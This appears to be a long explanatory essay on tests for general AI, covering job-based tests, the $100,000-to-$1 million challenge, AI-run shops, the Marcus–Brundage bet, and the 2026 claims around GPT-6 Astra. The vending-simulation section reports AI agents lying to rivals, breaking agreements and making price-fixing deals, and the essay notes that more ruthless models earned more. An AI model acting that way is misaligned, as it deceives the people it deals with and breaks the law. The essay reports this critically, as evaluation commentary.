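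One remedy is to give the final exam both before and after the course. Suppose a student's score rises from 20 to 80 per cent, while a model's rises from 85 to 88. The model would get the better degree, but the student has gained three-quarters of the marks still available and the model only a fifth. Lecturers could also teach something no model has seen, such as a language they invented for the course.

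Adams and colleagues describe a school version that comes closer to measuring learning. The AI attends a real high-school class as an animated figure on a large screen. It must progress from simple to advanced problems using the textbook's methods, and evaluators assess how it solves them as well as its answers. They also survey the other students and may check whether the AI's presence affects their learning. If necessary, hidden staff can handle tasks such as speech recognition so that weaknesses in those areas do not distort the results.

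This kind of test may be harder for current systems than the exams themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories. A model might still complete a degree by keeping good notes, as coding agents do on long projects. The university would have to decide whether to allow this, but a ban would be hard to justify because human students take notes too.

### Doing the jobs that people are paid for

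Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction they could do acceptably. Nilsson used the term "human-level AI", but he clearly meant this as a test of general AI.

Nils Nilsson's sample of jobs, which Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces, includes receptionist, roofer's helper, paralegal, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of them, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" According to MIRI, he also decided that machines only need to be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers use them, because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway.

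Nilsson argued for a single system that people could teach to do any of the jobs, rather than a separate program for each. Without this condition, a company could pass by bundling thousands of narrow programs together. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach, after the programming instruction that selects which piece of code to run. If the judges added a few occupations that the developers had not expected, the bundle would fail, but a system that could learn might pass.

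MIRI, which leaned towards Nilsson's test in 2013, suggested giving machines the vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this was a little unfair, since no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. An AI that could do every job on Nilsson's list would therefore be much more versatile than any human, and one that could do only half of them might be as general as a person.

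The fraction also depends on what researchers count. In a town with 70 cleaners, 20 programmers and 10 paralegals, an AI that could do the work of the programmers and paralegals would cover two of the three occupations but only 30 per cent of the jobs. If researchers counted only work done at a computer, it would cover 100 per cent.

Counting tasks instead of jobs is also a problem for any estimate of how much paid remote work agents can do. If an agent completes 90 per cent of an accountant's tasks, the employer still needs someone to do the rest and find the agent's mistakes. The fairest measure would be the share of whole projects that paying clients accept without repairs when they don't know whether a person or a machine did the work.

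Machines can also take over work without doing it the way people do. Davis notes that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of replacing one worker in it. "Dishwasher" is on Nilsson's list, and machines have washed dishes for more than a century without any intelligence.

### Remote work designed by a judge

Developers can prepare for any list of jobs they have seen. Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes keeping the work secret until the test begins. His Turing-AGI test gives an AI system or a skilled professional a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then answering calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

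Ng presents this as a test of general AI. He thinks companies have made "AGI" a term of hype by setting a much lower bar for it, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives deciding what to invest in. He would welcome a result in which every system failed, because it would lower expectations and make an investment bubble less likely.

Ng's main improvement is that the judge can choose any task, whereas developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of published questions. The judge in Turing's game has the same freedom, but the machine has to seem human, which can reward skills that employers don't need. Ng says that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's game, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

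Ng does not say how many jobs a system has to do. One week in a call centre would show little about the system's range. If the judges set 20 jobs from different fields and compared the system with a specialist in each, almost every human would fail the same test. A better comparison might be a capable professional who is new to the job and gets the same training. The test would then measure how well the system learns unfamiliar work, which is closer to what people mean by general intelligence. It would still leave out physical work, and a few days is too short to show whether a system can hold a job for a year.

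### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shipping companies, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, all with minimal oversight.

He called this a "modern Turing test" but did not offer it as a test of general AI. According to ACS's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*, he wanted to know what a machine could do, whether or not it was "intelligent as such". He calls a system that passes "artificial capable intelligence", which he distinguishes from general AI.

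To increase tenfold in six months, the money has to grow by about 47 per cent a month. Most people would miss that target, so an AI's failure, like failure in the Einstein test, would be only weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

Suleyman expected AI to pass the test within two years, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). By January 2026 he had added the word "legally" to the test and was still calling it the next big milestone on the way to general AI, according to Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

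### AI agents that have run shops

The closest trials have given agents a more modest task, running a small shop at a profit. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run an automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent, known as Claudius, lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

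Claudius did better in a second phase, with newer models and more tools, including software for keeping track of customers. It expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that people could still manipulate it and that it ran into more legal problems. A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices did worse. Futurism reports that its agent started with $1,000 and went broke buying things including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

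In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude models. Luna received $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed applicants and hired the staff. The shop sells goods such as books, candles and greeting cards.

Luna has not made a profit. After five months it had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). But Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it was down $62,000 after four months, so one of these figures may come from confusing the money lost with the money left. Either way, the business is far from viable. Rent at $7,500 a month and about $20,000 for the AI itself add up to about $57,500 over the five months, nearly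 three times the revenue, before wages or stock.

Luna made some ordinary commercial mistakes, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25, but its failures as a manager are more revealing. It wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether they were still a good fit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It also approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close because it had no staff.

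Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, sees a persistent weakness in agents, which often fail to act unless somebody prompts them. Luna knew what to do about the late employee once someone asked, but a manager has to notice such problems without being asked. A short test with a judge who gives regular feedback could easily miss this weakness.

Luna also had a good deal of human help, so the experiment would not count as unaided even if the shop became profitable. Andon Labs handled permits, formally employed the staff, and stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law. One employee told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss".

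### Profit from luck or broken rules

Even a large profit would not prove much on its own. Suppose an agent stakes the whole $100,000 on a fair bet that pays ten times the stake. It has a 10 per cent chance of reaching $1 million without any business skill. If a company runs 20 such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent, and the company could publish only the winner. Suleyman's original wording rules out a casino because the agent has to sell something online, but a shop can also gamble everything on one fashionable toy. His 2026 wording doesn't mention retail, so a lucky purchase of shares would seem to count.

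Simulations reduce the role of luck because researchers can repeat them. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It handles stock, prices and daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The main score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. For comparison, Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year.

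An agent can earn its profit dishonestly in a simulation. In July 2026 Andon Labs reported on a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it had lied repeatedly and broken 11 agreements.

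Some of these were agreements to fix prices, which are generally illegal between competing businesses in the United States even if nobody keeps to them. A real business that made its money this way would fail the test under Suleyman's later wording. Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more profit in his company's tests, so a test that only requires making money may favour systems that nobody should trust with a business.

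The behaviour also varies between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as an improvement on earlier models that had deceived others, and Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards their behaviour. Judges would therefore have to examine the emails and accounts of every system that passed. They would also need a record of every attempt, as in the year-long software test. They should give the same sum to a group of human entrepreneurs to see how often skilled people succeed.

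### An AI population that could survive without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, proposed a far more demanding milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She called it a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power stations they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar definition of general AI the year before.

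Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to maintain the electricity supply and repair the buildings that hold their chips. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Later they would run short of some materials and have to find substitutes. They might also have to prepare for a geomagnetic storm, and eventually they would need science and technology that no human had developed.

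Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI because people can so easily weaken its meaning. As an alternative, she offers the milestone of machines that could survive without us, which is much harder to misunderstand. Some commentators had said that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She disagreed, saying that it could not, for example, run a vending machine profitably, but she did not find the argument very interesting. People interpret phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" very differently.

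She forecasts that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She suspects that many people who say general AI has already arrived would find this crazy, and she considers that an advantage of the milestone because it reveals a real disagreement. The milestone also relates directly to the danger she studies, because AIs that killed every human before they could sustain themselves would also destroy themselves.

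Whether a population of AIs qualifies depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AIs are. The AIs might know how to run a power station and still fail because people had never installed the robots to do it. Cotra prefers the test this way because she expects companies to automate the AI industry within a couple of years of being able to. But as a test of general AI, it has the same flaw as the coffee test on a much larger scale, since systems as intelligent as any person could fail if they had no robots to do the physical work.

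Nobody could run the full test. Cotra expects a period in which people still do occasional jobs in the supply chain and it is unclear whether AIs could replace them. Judges could reduce the doubt by having AIs run a chip factory, along with the mines and power stations that supply it, for a year with no people on site. A year would still be too short to show how the AIs would cope with a once-a-century disaster.

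## Lists of tasks in bets and forecasting questions

A robot that makes coffee or an agent that earns a million dollars might be good at little else. Some people have tried to solve this problem by listing several tasks and requiring AI to do most of them. The best-known lists come from bets and forecasting questions, because people who stake money on an answer need to agree beforehand on what would settle it. They also need a method of resolution, either judges or a rule, to decide the outcome.

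### Gary Marcus's offer to Elon Musk

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that general AI would probably arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus drew up five tasks and said that general AI would have to do at least three:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
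- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to someone who is not an expert.
- Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000, according to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

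He might have done well to accept. In early 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI a 96 per cent chance of achieving more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. They gave it a 99 per cent chance on the novel and 90 per cent on the proofs (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

### The terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet about a longer list of tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier and expected rapid progress. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

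At these odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. Metaculus users gave him 17 per cent in early 2025. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

Four of the ten tasks come from the 2022 list. Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking and other physical tasks because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had followed robotics less closely. As a result, a system could pass without being able to do any physical work.

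A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the result. The judges may consult anyone and take months, so the answer might not come until well into 2028. Under the terms, they have to decide which tasks are technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work each. A task can therefore count even if nobody has tried it, for example because it has no commercial value.

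This is sensible, since an AI company may never bother to test its model on obituaries. But if nobody has run the test, the judges will have to predict its result or arrange for someone to run it. The terms don't specify who would pay, and one trial at the cost limit would cost about 45 times the combined stakes.

Developers may not use ten completely separate systems, but they may adapt a system to each task. Marcus and Brundage allow this because people also watch films and practise before they write a great screenplay. The rule against separate systems excludes the bundle of narrow programs that worried Nilsson, but it does not specify whether developers could use two or three systems.

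This could matter because AI companies often use several models together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said an internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny, and that work done by several systems does not show what any one of them can do.

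### The ten tasks in late 2026

Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two require experts, and four would test the limits of the most able people. The table lists the tasks in that order.

| Task | Human level | How judges could decide | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Ordinary adult | Measurement | Apparently no full trial |
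| Understand a new novel | Ordinary adult | Measurement | Perhaps achieved in 2025 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Ordinary adult | Fact-checking and taste | Apparently no full trial |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Measurement | Excellent on small puzzle games, mixed on commercial games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Expert | Fact-checking and taste | Praise from a legal AI company |
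| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | Measurement, except for "bug-free" | Much longer programs, but with bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Most able people | Taste | Apparently no blind trial |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most able people | Taste | Apparently no blind trial |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Most able people | Expert opinion | Major results in mathematics |
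| Turn published proofs into formal proofs | Most able people | Measurement | Many formal proofs, but apparently no trial on the agreed terms |

Organisers could test the film task by showing a system a film before its release and comparing the moments it marks as funny with recordings of audiences laughing. They could also ask about the plot and characters, but viewers can disagree about the answers. Readers of Marcus and Brundage's post argued over whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. Marcus replied that a great answer to an ambiguous question would be to say that it is hard to know and give the considerations on each side.

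A novel is easier for a language model because it is already text. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task by the end of 2025. A fair test would need unpublished novels, since a model may have been trained on thousands of discussions of a famous one.

Marcus and Brundage later specified that the biographies and obituaries should match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. An editor could check every fact against sources, but the pieces also have to be engaging, which is a matter of taste.

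**Video games.** The closest formal test is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules and goals of small games without instructions. With its adapted harness, Astra took an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, and these games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

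Commercial games are longer and less predictable. Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June 2026 after about 50 hours of play, but the game dates from 2004 and many guides to it are online. The card game Slay the Spire 2 is a better test of learning because it came out in 2026. Agents using software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. These results fall short of mastering "almost any" new game, although the terms require only the basics.

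**Legal briefs.** Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, compared Astra's approach with that of "a discerning lawyer", but his comment is weak evidence because it appeared in OpenAI's launch announcement. One good brief would also prove little. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post complained that the bet doesn't address repeatability and so invites cherry-picking. A system that invents a case in one brief out of 50 would almost certainly pass a test of a single brief, but would have only about a 13 per cent chance of writing 100 briefs without inventing a case.

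**Code.** Agents have written programs far longer than 10,000 lines, including Anthropic's C compiler, but these had many bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in September Astra scored 67 on an index of coding ability, about level with Claude Fable 5 and three points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1. Such an index is useful for comparing models but cannot show that a particular program has no bugs.

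**Books and screenplays.** The prizes named in the bet go to only a few works a year, and good judges often disagree about which ones deserve them. One reader suggested giving judges unfamiliar books or screenplays by people and machines, and passing an AI if they placed its work among the award winners. This would at least stop the judges from marking a book down because a machine wrote it. The judges would also have to check how much a person had edited the work, since the bet allows little or no human involvement.

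**Scientific discoveries.** The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are the best evidence here, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science, and how much human guidance is too much. They would also have only months to judge, and scientists can take decades to agree that a discovery has changed their field.

**Formal proofs.** AI systems now write formal proofs of some of the hardest results in mathematics. The bet instead requires AI to convert proofs that mathematicians have already published into formal ones. A published proof may leave out steps or rely on results that nobody has formalised, so converting it can be difficult, even though this seems easier than discovering a proof.

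### How close Brundage is to eight

In early 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged the prediction correct. On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus estimated that the model might do one or two of them, according to Diario TI. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he acknowledged its progress in programming but denied that good benchmark results prove general ability. Brundage does not seem to have published his own count.

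Marcus's estimate is probably too low now because it predates the mathematical results of October and November, which are relevant to both the discovery task and the proof task. A generous judge might already accept five tasks (discovery, proof, the novels, the games and the legal briefs), though a strict judge could reject most of them because nobody has run a proper trial.

The economist Basil Halperin also told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that AI had not met the standard set by the list. His example was using GPT-5.6 to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, which took three hours of supervision. But that task isn't on the list, and he didn't use Astra.

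Brundage can win without a prize-worthy book or screenplay, but only if the judges accept all eight other tasks. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, he would have a 43 per cent chance of getting all eight. In reality the chances are linked, since a better model would probably improve at several tasks together. Still, a single strict ruling, for example on the word "bug-free", could decide the bet.

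A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score only six points, and would still need to complete two of the four tasks that test the most able people. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several items on the list look more like superintelligence than general AI. Like Musk's similar objection to the Einstein test, this is a good reason not to read much into a failure.

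Roytburg's article obscures this problem by describing the ten tasks as a way to make another definition concrete, one that compares AI with a well-educated adult. But the bet is older than that definition, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, and few well-educated adults can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Eight successes would be much better evidence than a single impressive feat, but five or six would not settle the question.

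### Repairing the proof and programming tasks

Marcus's original wording asked a system to formalise "arbitrary" proofs. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about this, and he and Davis discussed how to change it. A ten-page proof may rely on an earlier theorem whose proof runs to 500 pages. If nobody has added that theorem to a formal library, the system would have to formalise all 510 pages. The result would then depend heavily on what others had already added to the library.

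The revised terms limit the test to proofs that use theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries or can be added in a limited number of extra pages. A system must formalise proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and succeed with all 20. This is much closer to a usable pass criterion, because it specifies a sample and a score. However, the published terms do not specify who chooses the papers, and they leave the number of extra pages "TBA", although a limit of 20 pages would make a very different test from a limit of 500.

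The programming task is harder to check because testing cannot show that a program is free of bugs. Even if a program passes every test, another input might crash it. A formal proof can sometimes show that a program meets an exact specification, but the bet starts from a description in ordinary language. Somebody would first have to turn that description into an exact specification, and might misunderstand what the customer wanted.

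A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, adapted the task from the 2022 list for the question *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. The user calls "bug-free" silly and untestable, so the AI passes if its program has no more bugs than a human programmer's version.

| Marcus's wording | Manifold's version |
|---|---|
| Bug-free | No more bugs than a person's version |
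| No gluing together existing libraries | Uses libraries no more than human programmers normally do |
| Any program of more than 10,000 lines | Typical projects that an average programmer at a large technology company could complete |
| In 2029 | By the end of 2029 |

The comparison with people is an improvement, since nobody expects a programmer to write 10,000 lines without a mistake. The rule on libraries also makes more sense, because almost all modern software uses other people's code. But the user still has to judge whether many small bugs are worse than one serious one. In July 2025, traders put the chance of success at this easier version of Marcus's task at 80 per cent.

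Neither version specifies very precisely how hard the program should be to write. As a reader of Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out, an operating system kernel or a compiler is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging website. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty, because 10,000 lines in one programming language can express far more than 10,000 lines in another. The judges could avoid both problems by naming 20 projects in advance and paying professionals to write the same programs for comparison.

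### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

Metaculus has two well-known questions on when general AI will arrive, one for "weakly general" AI and one with a stricter standard. Each defines general AI by four tasks that a single system must do.

| Area | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
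| Knowledge and language | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% on the exam benchmark MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Problem-solving | Match the top quarter of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS at the first attempt |
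| Learning or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

A Winograd schema is a sentence that is easy to interpret with common sense but hard without it. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Davis helped to create the original challenge, and in 2022 he, Marcus and several colleagues published a paper on its defeat. They did not think machines had acquired common sense, even though language models had scored over 90 per cent on the original sentences.

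The weak question has been hard to settle, even though current models far exceed the ability it was meant to capture, because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Language models learn from a large part of the internet, which contains many more exams than that, and companies do not publish everything they train on. A model could get full marks and still break the rule, and outsiders could not easily check.

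The Loebner Prize requirement is also hard to judge, because the contest last took place in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal. The question asks only for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so a system can still meet the requirement now that the contest has ended. But someone has to decide whether the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 was close enough to the Loebner format.

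A dataset can also become useless while it is still available. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and AI companies lost interest in it as their models approached the top score. In 2024, Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined. If the answer key were wrong for a third of the questions in a subject, an expert who answered every question correctly would score only about 67 per cent. That expert would fail the strong question's requirement of 75 per cent in every subject, but a system that had learned the mistakes in the key could pass.

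The researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet to people who expected AI to advance very quickly. They bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by January 2026. One milestone was a score above 80 per cent in every MMLU subject, and another was a very expensive training run. Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* give them an 8 per cent chance of winning. The milestones were signs of progress, not a test of general AI. Most are easier to check than whether a novel is of Pulitzer calibre, but a score or a budget shows much less about how general a system is.

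The model car task is physical, so no language model can pass it by remembering an answer, and one demonstration is enough. But, as with the coffee test, the result depends on robot hands, a dependence that Marcus and Brundage deliberately avoided.

### Scott Alexander's bet on image generators

A bet can go wrong even when the task is small and the terms are fairly exact. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon learn to combine objects correctly. At the time they often muddled requests, for example by putting a hat on a man instead of on his cat. The bet was about this weakness, not general AI.

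They agreed on five prompts, which involved a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, a fox wearing lipstick, and a farmer holding a red basketball. An image generator would produce ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. They named a judge in case they disagreed.

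Alexander declared victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced the human figures with robots. Readers also disputed whether some of the pictures matched the prompts, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 he claimed victory again, correctly, using pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Alexander's early claim to have won shows why a bettor should not decide the result alone. Replacing a farmer with a robot changed the agreed test, though the change may seem trivial, and Alexander had an obvious interest in accepting it. The judges in the Marcus–Brundage bet will face much larger questions of this kind, and their independence from both men is one of the bet's better features.

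Even in 2025, readers disagreed about a picture made to celebrate the win. It showed a fox with a raven on its shoulder and a red basketball under its arm. Some thought the shoulder was not properly attached to the fox, and others argued about whether the ball was red or orange. A phrase such as "correct in every detail" still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a detail.

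Marcus objected that well-known examples are a poor test of general ability, because developers can train on them. One reader responded by trying slightly altered versions of Marcus's examples on GPT-4o. The model correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue cube, with a white cylinder nearby, but made many mistakes when asked for a woman writing with her left hand beside a watch showing 3:20. It had evidently learned more than the five prompts in the bet, though it was still unreliable.

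## The claim of September 2026 that general AI had arrived

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia both said that general AI had arrived, but neither named a test for it. Marcus and Brundage, by contrast, had written down their terms three years before the deadline.

### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports. The company's launch materials did not claim that AGI had arrived.

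Brockman had once expected general AI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognise. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called it "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This makes his claim hard to refute, because a critic who finds a serious weakness in Astra must still rule out the other two models.

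On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived," adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. Huang offered no evidence for his claim, and his financial interest is a good reason to want some, though it doesn't make him wrong.

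He had made a similar announcement in March. That time he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had at least proposed a test, building a company worth $1 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more dismissive of the term, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast released two days before the launch, Information Age reports. He still thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, but said declaring its arrival would have no significance.

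### OpenAI's definitions of general AI

OpenAI has published two definitions of general AI that Brockman could have used. Its charter requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Elsewhere, the company describes systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) presents this second definition alongside his remarks.

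The charter comes closer to a pass criterion. It has two conditions, since the system must do most valuable work better than people and must do it without constant direction. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this definition with Astra's results on three benchmarks:

- On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes.
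- On Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, it scored 59.3 per cent.
- On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps, it scored 41.4 per cent.

These scores show progress towards autonomy, but not that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. An employer whose system scored 41.4 per cent on its workflows would still need staff to finish or correct much of the work. None of these benchmarks covers physical jobs, which the charter doesn't exclude.

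Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to both definitions. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. A nanny's work counts, for example, while a parent may do the same work for nothing. As for "generally smarter than humans", she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools.

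### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

People supporting the claim most often cited a result from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games without instructions. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Because the games are unfamiliar, a player has to learn by experiment, and factual knowledge helps little. Leading models had scored only about 1 per cent before Astra, according to Forrester.

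The non-profit foundation that runs the benchmark first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, which makes the comparison tougher than it sounds.

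Astra achieved this with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six reasoning effort settings.

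| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapted one. Astra seems to have struggled mainly to keep track of what it had already worked out. Playing with the standard harness is like forgetting everything between turns and having to rely on a notebook.

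The 62.7 per cent score is therefore better for comparing models, since they all play under the same conditions, while the 99.9 per cent score is better for comparing Astra with people, who also remember their own reasoning during a game. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, quotes an estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 30 per cent with a harness similar to Astra's adapted one, against 7.8 per cent without it. If that is right, most of the improvement from Sol to Astra came from the model rather than the harness.

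Some researchers distrusted the headline figure because a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists had given 98.6 per cent instead. Live Science reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University attributed this and other revisions to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes until the score peaks. This revision may have a simpler explanation, since both figures appear in ARC Prize's results at different effort settings. Reporting the best of six settings makes a model look slightly better, but even the lowest score here was above 96 per cent.

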